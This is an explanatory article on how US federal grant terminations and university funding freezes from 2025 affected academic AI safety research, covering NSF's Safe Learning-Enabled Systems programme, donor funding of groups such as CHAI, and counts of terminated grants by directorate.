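# US federal science funding cuts since 2025 and academic AI safety research

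## How was academic AI safety research funded before 2025?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is about how to build AI systems that do not cause harm, and how to find out whether a given system might. Companies, government bodies, non-profit organisations and universities all do this research. Before 2025, US universities funded theirs mainly through federal grants and private donations. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was the leading federal funder. In a statement on the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, it called itself the primary federal investor in AI research outside defence. The main private donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

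From early 2025 the federal government ended research grants early, withheld federal money from whole universities and proposed deep cuts to NSF and to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Most published figures on these actions cover all of science. The effect of these actions on AI safety research depends on how the field was funded beforehand, and records of that funding are incomplete. NSF publishes its individual awards and some donors publish their grants, but university groups seldom publish a full budget.

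### Two meanings of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety is research meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), methods for human oversight, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is a clear example. Its researchers start from a control problem described on CHAI's *About* page: people cannot predict the solutions that very capable machines will find, and some may do irreversible damage.

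The broad sense of "safety" includes all of that, plus the robustness of learning systems, fairness, privacy, deepfake detection and AI literacy. Many computer scientists use the word to mean something within this broader range. In February 2025, NSF grantees and other researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania to discuss safe AI. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett, Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the participants had no single concise definition, and sorts the definitions they gave into three groups. The first group concerns the state of the system, such as a requirement that an autonomous car never exceed the speed limit. The second concerns resistance to attackers. The third concerns the people who interact with the system, so a model that gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons would count as unsafe.

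The choice of definition changes every later answer. A grant for detecting deepfakes counts as AI safety only under the broad definition, so if an agency terminates it, AI safety funding falls under that definition but not under the narrow one. A donor offering replacement money who cares mainly about severe harm from advanced AI may fund a good deal of alignment work but not the deepfake project. Comparing losses under the broad definition with gifts under the narrow one therefore produces a nearly meaningless figure.

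### How a federal grant works

A professor, whom NSF calls the principal investigator, writes a proposal, and the university submits it. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals on AI safety, describes the usual steps and allowed project descriptions of up to 15 pages. A programme officer at NSF reviews the proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts, on two criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). NSF's examples of broader impacts at that time included fuller participation in science by women, people with disabilities and underrepresented groups. The programme officer then makes a recommendation to a division director, and NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months.

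Even after a favourable answer, only a grants officer can commit NSF's funds. A professor who hires a student on the strength of an encouraging talk with a programme officer does so at their own risk. NSF makes the award to the university, with a budget broken down by category of expense. It planned standard grants for this programme, which commit the full sum at the outset, whereas continuing grants add money in instalments. Either way, the university draws the money as the lab incurs costs, so a three-year grant can still have a large unspent balance well into its term. The professor must send NSF a report every year. If a report is missing, NSF holds up later instalments and the professor's other pending proposals.

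Computing labs spend most of their money on people. A grant typically pays for doctoral students' stipends and tuition, postdoctoral researchers' salaries, and a month or two of the professor's summer salary, as well as equipment, computing and travel. The university pays the professor during the academic year, so when a grant ends early, the professor usually still has a job, but the students' and postdocs' positions become uncertain.

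Part of the award goes to the university rather than the lab, to cover indirect costs, which are the costs of buildings, administration and shared services. The university negotiates a rate with the government and adds that percentage to most direct costs (equipment and tuition are common exceptions). If the rate were 50% and applied to all direct costs, an $800,000 award would give the lab about $533,000 to spend and the university about $267,000 (50% of $533,000). A lower rate first reduces the university's central budget, and affects the lab only if the university passes the loss on.

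Five terms describe what the government can do to this funding. The examples below use an imaginary lab that has spent $300,000 of a three-year, $800,000 grant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | The agency ends an active grant before its end date and withholds the unspent money. | The lab gets a notice in its fourteenth month and loses the remaining $500,000. |
| Suspension | The agency stops work and payment on a grant without formally ending it. | Payments stop in March and start again in September. The $500,000 still exists, but for six months the university must cover the students' pay or let them go. |
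| Funding freeze | The government withholds many or all federal grants from one university, whatever their subject. | The government is in dispute with the university's leadership. The lab's payments stop, and so do those of the cancer researchers next door. |
| Budget request | The President proposes a budget to Congress. It has no force until Congress acts. | The President asks Congress to halve NSF's budget. The lab's grant goes on as before. |
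| Appropriation | Congress gives an agency a sum by law for a fiscal year (FY), which begins on 1 October. | Congress votes NSF the same sum as last year. NSF can make new grants, and the lab can apply for one. |

A lab whose grant is terminated loses money it had already included in its plans. A low appropriation mostly causes the lab to miss out on its next grant, which it may not have applied for yet, so lists of cancelled awards don't include that loss.

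### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The rules above come from the call for proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), an NSF programme devoted entirely to AI safety. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car or a medical tool trained on patient data. SLES was part of the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), NSF's main directorate for AI research. NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving.

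NSF published the call on 27 February 2023, with deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. It planned to spend $20 million, split evenly between FY 2023 and FY 2024, on about nine awards a year. These would include up to five Foundation projects, each worth at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four Synergy projects, each worth at most $1.5 million over four years.

NSF issued the call on the reasoning that the usual way of evaluating machine learning gives only limited assurance. Developers score a model on a fixed set of test cases, but a system in a hospital or on a road will meet conditions missing from the test set. NSF therefore wanted guarantees for the system as a whole. Applicants had to define safety for their system in plain English, state the assumptions about its environment under which the guarantee would hold, propose a technique for establishing how far the system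 met that definition, and check the technique by simulation, prototype or trial. Synergy teams had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system, and NSF would return a Synergy proposal without review if it had no plan to do so.

Parts of the call cover AI safety in the narrow sense. Its list of undesirable behaviours includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to how alignment researchers describe their central problem. It also invited work on methods for reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. Other parts defined AI safety differently from how most researchers in the field would. NSF ruled out proposals on defending systems against adversaries, which excluded much of the work on jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards. It also ruled out work that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

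Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF for the programme, equal to a quarter of what NSF planned to award, and NSF was to pass the money on to the projects. NSF alone chose the winners, but donors could observe the reviews and read them without the reviewers' names, and NSF would share information from the grantees' reports with them. Because SLES awards combined donor and taxpayer money, terminating an award could in principle hold up both.

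NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, giving $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. NSF's summaries list 15 universities and research institutes, and most of the projects concern machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team planned to build a monitor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios in which driving software fails, and then strengthen the software against them. Virginia Tech and Berkeley received funding for work on power systems, and Wisconsin for work on detecting data unlike anything a system was trained on.

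Only two of the 11 summaries are mainly about AI that generates text or other sequences. Harvard's project sought theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour, and its title refers to the "near and long term". A joint project of the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois aimed to verify and enforce safety constraints on generated output, with alignment to human values among its stated goals. All 11 projects are AI safety in the broad sense, but judging by the summaries alone, only these two clearly fit the narrow sense. At the average award, they would account for about $2 million of the $10.9 million. This is a cautious estimate, not an official count, because some of the robotics work may well carry over to more advanced systems.

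A second round followed in 2024. NSF's page for the programme gives no total for it, but other sources report individual awards. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois won $800,000 to develop automatic measures of when a large language model contradicts itself or invents facts. The University of New Hampshire received $1,499,417, almost the maximum, for robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people at home. UNH's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* gives the start date as 30 August 2024. CPS-VO, a site for researchers who combine computing with physical machinery, lists two more SLES projects, one on combining two styles of machine learning and the other on finding and repairing faults in autonomous vehicles. Of these four projects, Zhao and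 Zhang's is the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense.

A first-round project that began in autumn 2023 could run until 2026 or 2027, and a second-round project until 2027 or 2028. Projects from both rounds could therefore still have had money to spend when the terminations began in 2025.

SLES no longer takes proposals, but it ended on schedule, before the cuts that began in 2025. Its page on the NSF website is marked "Archived", with no date or reason. NSF had planned from the beginning to run the programme only in FY 2023 and FY 2024. While the call was still open, Potomac Officers Club, a networking organisation for government contractors, described 16 January 2024 as the second and final deadline. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an entry in a commercial database of federal grants, has an archive date of 15 February 2024, eleven months before the change of administration.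 It is unclear from the record why no third call followed. Alur and colleagues refer to the "first two iterations" of the call, which does not rule out a third.

The SLES investigators met for a workshop on 26 February 2025, just as the upheaval in federal science funding was starting. Most came from control theory, from research on physical machines under computer control, or from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. Control theorists have long treated safety as keeping a system inside a set of safe states, so a drone that starts in the set must never leave it. Formal methods researchers try to prove such a property for every possible input. But neural networks are too large and irregular for most of these proofs, and many of the properties people care about, such as whether an image shows a pedestrian, have no mathematical definition.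 Researchers instead use guarantees that hold with some probability, which can miss rare events, or monitors that check the system as it runs, often without a right answer to compare its output with.

The organisers also invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory, because they thought the SLES group was too narrow a base for the subject. One of the four discussion groups dealt with attacks and defences, which SLES had excluded. The report argues that government should pay universities to study safety because it is hard to sell and companies therefore give it less priority. The people making this argument would be among those to receive the money. Still, their argument explains why researchers with SLES grants looked to the federal government for their next grant, and it fits the Illinois team's statement to Adams that they intended to ask NSF for extended support once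 their first award ran out.

SLES was also small beside NSF's other spending on AI safety in the broad sense. In a single round, NSF and its partners put $140 million into seven new AI research institutes, whose aims included ethical and trustworthy AI, climate, education and public health. NSF and a group of philanthropic partners gave more than $18 million to 44 teams for work on ethical and social questions about new technology of all kinds. Both sums also paid for much work outside AI safety, even broadly defined.

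### The money behind particular groups

The effect of a federal cut on a research group depends first on the group's exposure, the federal share of its budget. A group that spends $2 million a year, including $500,000 from federal agencies, has an exposure of 25%. Exposure is hard to calculate because award databases list federal funding project by project, and hardly any groups publish their total budgets.

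The funding record for CHAI at Berkeley is the closest to complete. Open Philanthropy helped to launch the centre in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years. Its leader, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. His only listed federal source was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, which gave about $280,000. That is less than 4% of the $7.7 million total, but the percentage is only a rough guide because the sums cover different periods and do not make up a budget.

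Russell had also applied for an NSF grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Spread evenly, the grant would have added $0.7 million to $1 million a year to the roughly $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy and $150,000 from Leverhulme, bringing the federal share of the combined funding to about 36% to 44%. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for NSF's answer, partly because competition for such grants was so strong.

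CHAI continued to rely mainly on donors. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, which is more than NSF gave to all 11 projects in the first round of SLES. According to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), the centre's primary support came from gifts by organisations and individuals. It had nine faculty investigators, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five at the time. The centre held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, with NSF money, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023). Open Philanthropy had given CHAI a little more than $17.1 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Two smaller donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, had added about $780,000 and $120,000 respectively. Open Philanthropy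 supplied about 95% of the total, so CHAI was much more vulnerable to a change of mind at that foundation than to cuts at NSF.

These figures cover only the centre itself. CHAI's faculty members also run their own laboratories, where they can hold federal grants. Berkeley took part in two of the first 11 SLES projects as well, so a low figure for CHAI is weak evidence about funding for AI safety, broadly defined, at Berkeley. CHAI and SLES also share people. Jaime Fernández Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy both trained at CHAI, took posts at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon respectively, and attended the SLES workshop in 2025.

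*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's ASSET centre for trustworthy AI, reports that faculty there won two of the first SLES awards, one in each size category. GRASP is the engineering school's robotics laboratory, and ASSET is part of the same school. In the larger project, which began in October 2023, four professors set out to train a kitchen robot to cook pasta and lay a table under written safety rules, using pictures to show it hazards such as spilt water. Under the programme's limits, the two awards together were worth between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Nobody has published ASSET's total budget, so the share of its funding that came from these awards can't be calculated. The same is true of the groups at Illinois and New Hampshire, which each have one SLES award on record. An award of that size could pay for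 most of a small lab or a minor part of a large one.

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which George Washington University helps to lead, was created with funding from NSF and NIST. It works on AI safety in the broad sense. George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the institute gave $685,000 to five studies, on topics such as AI-generated health information and trust in autonomous vehicles. Researchers with these small grants depend indirectly on federal money, but a search for their names in NSF's award records might not show it.

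Some work on advanced AI drew directly on neither NSF nor a large donor. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper on the risks developers should refuse to run, came out of a roundtable in Berkeley and a later online workshop. It credits a grants programme at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Federal money outside SLES also reached some work close to AI safety in the narrow sense. Two Drexel University researchers joined an NSF and Department of Energy pilot programme in 2024, and Drexel Magazine describes the university's project as an effort to make large language models more transparent and easier to oversee.

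Among this handful of groups, donors funded the best-known centre for AI safety research in the narrow sense, and federal agencies funded much of the research in the broad sense. This suggests a pattern, but the sample is too small and haphazard to give an average exposure for the field. Exposure also leaves out some of the ways a federal cut can affect a group. A doctoral student in a donor-funded centre may live on a federal fellowship. A university that loses federal grants across the board may stop hiring in every department, or cut the shared computing and administrative staff that all its labs rely on, which would affect even a group with no federal grants.

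## Which NSF grants were terminated, and did any of them fund AI safety?

NSF began terminating grants in weekly rounds on 18 April 2025, and by 21 May its own list included 1,752 terminated grants. Most of the terminated funding was for education programmes. Journalists have described a few terminated grants that fit AI safety in the broad sense, including work on deepfake detection and AI literacy, but none that clearly fits the narrow sense. This is fairly weak evidence that NSF spared the narrow field, because no published analysis has checked the whole list for AI safety work.

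### How the terminations unfolded

Political pressure over NSF's choice of grants began before the change of administration. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a list of about 3,400 NSF grants. He described them as "questionable projects" that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda" (The Hechinger Report, 2025). The grants he targeted were worth $2.02 billion, according to the Daily Record's *‘I was shocked and saddened’* (2025). In February 2025 NSF internally reviewed awards containing words related to DEI, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Water Education Foundation's *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*.

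Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, arrived at NSF on 14 April. On 18 April, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a statement of priorities, and the first termination notices went out the same day.

The statement, on NSF's guidance page for grantees (NSF, 2025), kept the two review criteria but narrowed what could count towards broader impacts. Efforts to widen participation in science now had to be open to all Americans and could not favour some groups over others. Research that benefited only particular groups no longer fitted NSF's priorities. In answers to common questions on the same page, NSF cited a presidential action of 20 January 2025 and said it would not support research to combat misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. According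 to E&E News' *Science agency slashes research awards*, NSF announced on 18 April that it was ending awards such as those on DEI and misinformation. By July the guidance page also listed environmental justice.

NSF emailed each notice to the university's office for sponsored research and changed the award's end date to the date of termination. The University of Minnesota told its researchers in *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* that the terminations took effect immediately, under a clause in NSF's general grant conditions. The university had 30 days to send NSF an itemised list of costs, and NSF would reimburse those incurred up to the termination date. Paying a doctoral student for the following month therefore generally became the university's responsibility.

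NSF also refused to consider appeals, reasoning that an appeal is for disputing an alleged failing, such as misconduct or a breach of the award's terms, and that it was not alleging any. But according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, NSF normally ends an award early only after a review for evidence that the project has broken its terms, and the grantee can appeal. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) reports that the refusal contradicted NSF's written policies. One researcher said she was following the old appeal procedure anyway. Some appeals may have worked, since Physics Today lists successful appeals among the ways terminated grants later regained their funding.

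Grant Witness, formerly called Grant Watch, keeps the fullest independent record of the terminations, combining reports from researchers with government data. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2025) analyses its records for April, which show 388 terminations on 18 April, 651 on 25 April and two in between. Official figures were slightly higher. DOGE claimed 402 for the first round, and *National Science Foundation accelerates purge of research grants* (Doyle, 2025) reports that NSF announced 701 in the second. Within weeks, Grant Witness had found about 94% of the official total of 1,103. Panchanathan resigned on 24 April, the day before the second round.

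NSF terminated more than 330 further grants on 2 May, all but two of them in education, and about 75 on 9 May, bringing the Grant Witness total to roughly 1,450. NSF then published its own list. *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*, by COSSA, an association that represents the social sciences, counts 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion on that list as of 21 May. Two groups of grants probably explain most of the difference of about 300. Nearly 200 of the terminated grants were Harvard's, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations as Layoffs and Closure of Division of Equity*, and were part of a dispute between the government and the whole university. Grant Witness also found that NSF's list included more than 90 grants that had already ended before their termination date.

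Cruz's list overlapped with the terminations but doesn't explain them. Of the 1,041 terminated grants in the April data, 469 (45%) were on the list, and the share had fallen to 40% by 7 May. Those 469 were about 14% of the 3,400 grants on the list, so NSF did not terminate most of them in April, though some had probably already ended. Several people told Nextgov/FCW anonymously that DOGE was behind the mass terminations. One pointed to the timing of DOGE's arrival, while another said that staff did not know who was making the decisions. NSF declined to comment.

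### The counts by directorate

The table shows how the April terminations were distributed. "Committed" is the money NSF had formally assigned to a grant, including any the lab had already spent.

| Directorate | Grants terminated, 18–25 April 2025 | Committed | On Cruz's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM Education | 416 | $321.8 million | 190 (46%) |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 266 | $77.6 million | 110 (41%) |
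| Engineering | 94 | $33.5 million | 49 (52%) |
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) | 85 | $44.6 million | 29 (34%) |
| Geosciences | 51 | $35.9 million | 25 (49%) |
| Biological Sciences | 45 | $27.5 million | 37 (82%) |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | 45 | $61.0 million | 9 (20%) |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 30 | $6.4 million | 17 (57%) |
| Office of the Director | 7 | $4.9 million | 3 (43%) |

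*Source: Thimons. Two further grants have no directorate on record.*

CISE, the main home of NSF's AI research, had about 8% of the terminated grants and 7% of the money, or $44.6 million. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) puts NSF's spending on computing research at about $1 billion in 2024, so the terminated CISE grants equal less than 5% of one year's spending. They are a smaller share of all active computing grants, because most of those run for several years. The losses could still be severe for the affected labs. Zhang (2025), in *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines*, reports that the April terminations across all fields included dozens of NSF's most prestigious grants for early-career faculty, who often have few other grants.

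These figures are not a final count. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, an undated page, gives the same 85 grants and $44.6 million for CISE, and 417 grants worth $322.7 million for STEM Education, but its rows add up to 1,043 grants, compared with NSF's 1,752. This is probably because the summary dates from the last days of April or the first days of May 2025, rather than because Grant Witness removed grants that NSF later reinstated. Five of the nine rows, including the one for CISE, match the April data to the dollar, and the other four each have one more grant. The Hechinger Report gives a Grant Watch total of at least 1,379 on 7 May, after a round of more than 330, which implies just under 1,050 before that round. The summary's CISE row therefore leaves out all later terminations and doesn't account for reinstatements, which came on a large scale only from late June.

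NSF's more recent list, of 21 May, includes 839 terminated grants in STEM Education and 320 in the social sciences, which leaves 593 for all the other directorates. COSSA gives no separate figure for CISE.

A later student project at George Washington University, *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* (Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami, 2025), counted 1,986 terminations in 2025 using Grant Witness data. That total seems to include grants NSF had since reinstated. About 850 were in the six directorates that mainly fund science and technology research, compared with 350 in April. If CISE had kept its April share of that group, it would have had around 200 terminations by December.

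That estimate is rough, because the later terminations followed a different pattern. California and Massachusetts went from 163 terminated grants in April to 734 by December, and that increase was about 60% of the national increase. Those states are home to the University of California and Harvard, both targets of action against the whole university. Terminations of that kind can affect any department, whatever it researches.

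The dollar figures can also overstate or understate what a lab lost. TidyTuesday's *National Science Foundation Grant Terminations under the Trump Administration* (2025) defines the value in the April data as the money NSF had committed. The imaginary lab that had spent $300,000 of an $800,000 standard grant would therefore be listed at $800,000, although it lost $500,000. A continuing grant can be understated. If NSF had committed only $400,000 of a planned $800,000, the grant would be listed at $400,000, which leaves out the later instalments the lab was counting on.

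Estimates of the unspent money are closer to the actual loss. On 29 August 2025, Physics Today reported that about $860 million remained in 1,552 terminated grants across all fields, with another 417 grants listed as possibly reinstated. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) gives $692.96 million. That figure rose to $762.46 million in June, a rise that *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) attributes to a change of method. Grant Witness now calculates the unspent amount as of the date when NSF first disrupted the grant.

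No one has published a figure for the unspent money in CISE grants, but the April data allow a rough estimate. Terminated grants across all fields had a median start date of August 2023 and a median end date of April 2026, so a typical grant had a little over a third of its term left. If CISE grants were typical and labs spent at a steady rate, about $16 million of the $44.6 million was unspent. The true figure may well be higher, because many labs take months to hire students and spend slowly at first.

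### Did NSF terminate any Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards?

The most direct way to find out whether NSF terminated AI safety grants is to check the awards made by Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), its programme devoted to AI safety. A researcher could take the SLES award numbers from NSF's public award search and look for them in the Grant Witness table, which lists each terminated grant's number, title, abstract and funding programme. The award search also shows end dates, which NSF changes when it terminates an award, so a terminated SLES award should now have an end date in 2025 instead of 2026, 2027 or 2028.

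No published analysis reports the result of either check, and no public account of a terminated SLES award has come to light. This is weak evidence that none was terminated. Journalists covered the terminations closely and an AI safety grant would have made a good story, but most of the researchers who lost grants never appeared in the press.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that the programme survived. GrantEngine, a commercial site that copies federal listings, shows an award supported by the partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy that ends on 31 July 2027. The award funds work tested on small-scale autonomous vehicles. If the listing is current, NSF has not terminated that award, but the listing doesn't show whether the programme's other awards survived.

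SLES research was also far from the topics NSF named. The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP laboratory lists one of its awards as "Bridging offline design and online adaptation in safe learning-enabled systems". Another award, led by Naira Hovakimyan at the University of Illinois and described by Tucker, is titled "SLES: Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures". A tube here is a region around a planned path, and the aim is to guarantee that the machine stays inside it. Neither title suggests work on DEI or misinformation.

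Awards with technical titles may still have been at risk. Outreach to underrepresented groups had counted towards broader impacts, so many abstracts end with a sentence or two about it, even in pure mathematics. A search for DEI words could therefore have found an SLES award about a robot arm if its abstract mentioned a summer school for girls. NSF's guidance applies the new rules on participation to all current and future awards. Nextgov/FCW also reports that the first round of terminations included projects on protecting cyber-physical systems (machinery controlled by computers). Many SLES researchers come from that field, but the article doesn't describe the projects or explain why NSF ended them.

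AI safety work could also have been among the grants terminated in NSF programmes other than SLES. One way to find it would be to search the titles and abstracts in the Grant Witness table for words such as "alignment", "interpretability", "robustness", "adversarial", "safety", "fairness" and "deepfake". No published study has done this either. Someone would also have to read the matches, because some of these words have other meanings. "Alignment" is common in education research, where it can mean matching lessons to a curriculum, and biologists align genetic sequences. Grant Witness gives a similar warning about its own searches of health research grants, in which "bias" has several meanings and "trans" appears in "transcription".

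The search would also miss relevant work. Neither of the two SLES titles contains any of the seven words, because both use "safe" instead of "safety". Their abstracts might, but the search could miss a project described only in terms of control theory or statistics. The underlying list also has gaps. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) notes that NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025, and that suspensions do not appear in public grant records. Grant Witness knows about the April 2026 suspensions of 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, only from news reports.

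Even without a search, the available figures suggest that the April terminations probably included few grants for AI safety research in the narrow sense, such as alignment or interpretability. Tarar and colleagues used keywords to mark each grant terminated in 2025 as DEI-focused or not. They marked 68.3% of grants across NSF and 56.7% in CISE as DEI-focused, leaving 43.3% of the CISE grants without a DEI keyword. If the same proportion held for the 85 CISE grants terminated in April, about 37 would have had no DEI keyword. The true number was probably lower, because the later terminations aimed at whole universities would have included more grants with no connection to DEI. Some of the 37 would also have concerned misinformation or censorship. A few alignment or interpretability grants could still have been among the others, or among the grants with a DEI keyword in their outreach plans.

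### Terminated awards in the broad sense

News reports describe several terminated awards that fit a broad definition of AI safety. None of the reports includes a project-specific reason from NSF, so any explanation of a particular termination is either the researcher's guess or an inference from the subject of the work.

Casey Fiesler's case is the best documented. Fiesler, a professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, had three NSF grants. Late on 18 April, she learned that NSF was terminating the one for research on building AI literacy, which had more than a year left to run. She told Miller and Zimmer (2025), of the New York Times, that she had thought this grant was "totally safe". She received no official explanation, but suspected that the word "misinformation" in the abstract was responsible. Her guess is plausible, since NSF named misinformation as a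 reason for terminations that same day. She also lost only one of her three grants, which suggests that NSF was selecting projects rather than researchers. But NSF was also cutting education grants heavily, which could also explain the termination, since AI literacy is an education topic.

The Rochester Institute of Technology had a grant to design a tool for detecting AI-fabricated videos and photos. Myers lists it among the scores of terminated grants on online content, and Nextgov/FCW names deepfake detection as one of the topics in the first round of terminations. The Rochester researchers have not published a guess about which wording led to the termination. The obvious candidate is again "misinformation", because proposals for deepfake detectors usually cite the harm that false images do to public debate. This is an inference from the grant's subject, and testing it would require the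 abstract. *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research*, an Associated Press story published by IBJ, mentions other terminated projects that aimed to help people detect deepfakes but does not name them.

The same story mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. This is fairness research, which is AI safety in the broad sense. The word "bias" may have linked it to DEI, although it is also a common technical term in statistics and machine learning. The story gives no official reason. NSF also terminated a University of Pittsburgh grant on the value of AI projects for students aged 9 to 14, according to Mahoning Matters' *Five research grants at Pitt are canceled, the highest number in Pennsylvania*. Like Fiesler's grant, it combined AI with education, and it could count as AI literacy.

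Two terminated grants from just outside AI safety help show how NSF chose which grants to end. Both funded GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for some users because of their gender. According to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*, NSF abruptly ended them in 2025, a few weeks after approving the project's latest annual report. The subject clearly falls under NSF's new rules on DEI, and the recent approval supports NSF's statement that these terminations were not about poor performance.

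The second case is harder to reconcile with NSF's stated aims. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer also at Boulder, lost a grant for studying how to get around internet censorship in China. He told Myers that officials might have seen the word "censorship" and assumed his project was about censoring Americans. If so, a policy meant to protect free speech ended research on helping people evade censors. That is also a guess, but it's hard to see how the project itself conflicted with NSF's priorities.

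### How well NSF's justification fits these cases

NSF's general argument is reasonable. It has always set priorities within the policy of Congress, the administration and its own director, and it is accountable for how it spends public money. An administration that thinks earlier grants favoured some groups over others can legitimately fund different work. The guidance still allows researchers to study people with particular characteristics when the research question requires it; NSF's example is technology for people with disabilities. The guidance lists AI first among the administration's priorities that NSF will continue to support, and nothing in it is directed against AI safety.

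The rule on misinformation is also narrower than some of the coverage implies. It covers research that could be used to restrict constitutionally protected speech "in a manner that advances a preferred narrative" on public matters. Almost any tool for analysing online content could be misused in that way. For example, a platform could use a deepfake detector to remove lawful political satire, so one could argue that deepfake detection meets the condition. How widely the rule applies therefore depends on how NSF judged individual projects, and NSF has not published those judgements. The New York Times reviewed abstracts of terminated grants for Myers's article and found none that called for censoring content.

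Critics also objected that NSF applied its new priorities to projects already under way, with staff and students on the payroll, instead of applying them only to new proposals and letting existing grants finish. One person told Nextgov/FCW that the basis for the terminations was especially "dubious" because NSF has statutory authority to broaden participation in science. NSF says it cannot fund awards that don't align with its priorities, but that doesn't explain why it could not let existing grants finish.

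The risk to AI safety grants depended largely on whether NSF chose which grants to terminate by reading them or by searching for words. NSF denies having a list of words that applicants should avoid, but that denial concerns new proposals, and its internal review in February looked for awards containing DEI-related words. Wustrow's case looks more like the result of a word search, as does Fiesler's if her guess is right. An interpretability grant would have been at little risk if NSF read abstracts closely, because AI research remained in favour under the new priorities, but a word search could have put it at risk over a single sentence about recruiting more women to computer science.

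## What did funding freezes at whole universities do to AI research groups?

In a funding freeze, officials chose a university and stopped its grants whatever their subject, so an AI safety grant could be stopped even if a search for words like "diversity" would not have flagged its abstract. Freezes could also stop a much larger share of the grants they covered. The terminations of April 2025 affected only a small part of NSF's computing grants. NSF terminated about 75% of its research grants to Harvard, according to Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, a reprint of a Nature news story. An alignment researcher at Harvard was therefore much more likely to lose a grant because of the university's dispute with the government than because of the wording of an abstract.

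Only two first-round Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) projects clearly fit the narrow sense of AI safety. Harvard had one, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shared the other with the University of Illinois. The government stopped grants at both Harvard and UCLA in 2025. Nobody has published whether those two awards were among them, but the scale of each freeze gives a rough idea of how likely that is.

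A freeze doesn't stop private gifts, so a donor-funded group such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley could largely keep working during one.

### The universities frozen in 2025

In most cases the administration accused the university of breaking federal anti-discrimination law, often by failing to protect Jewish students. Several universities made deals to get their money back, while Harvard and a group of University of California researchers sued.

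The table's sums for Harvard come from the Harvard Gazette's *Court victory for Harvard in research funding fight* (2025) and The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025). Those for UCLA come from the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration must restore hundreds of UCLA research grants, federal judge rules* (2025). The figures for the other six universities circulated widely in the press in 2025. They are less certain, because some came from officials who spoke anonymously.

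| University | Money affected | Government's reason | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts, then a further $450 million | Antisemitism on campus | Nearly five months | Court order; the government has appealed |
| UCLA | $584 million in about 800 grants | Antisemitism; discrimination in admissions | Two weeks for NSF grants, about eight for most others | Court orders |
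| Columbia | About $400 million | Antisemitism on campus | Over four months | Settlement of about $221 million |
| Brown | About $510 million | Antisemitism; diversity policies | About four months | Settlement; $50 million for workforce training |
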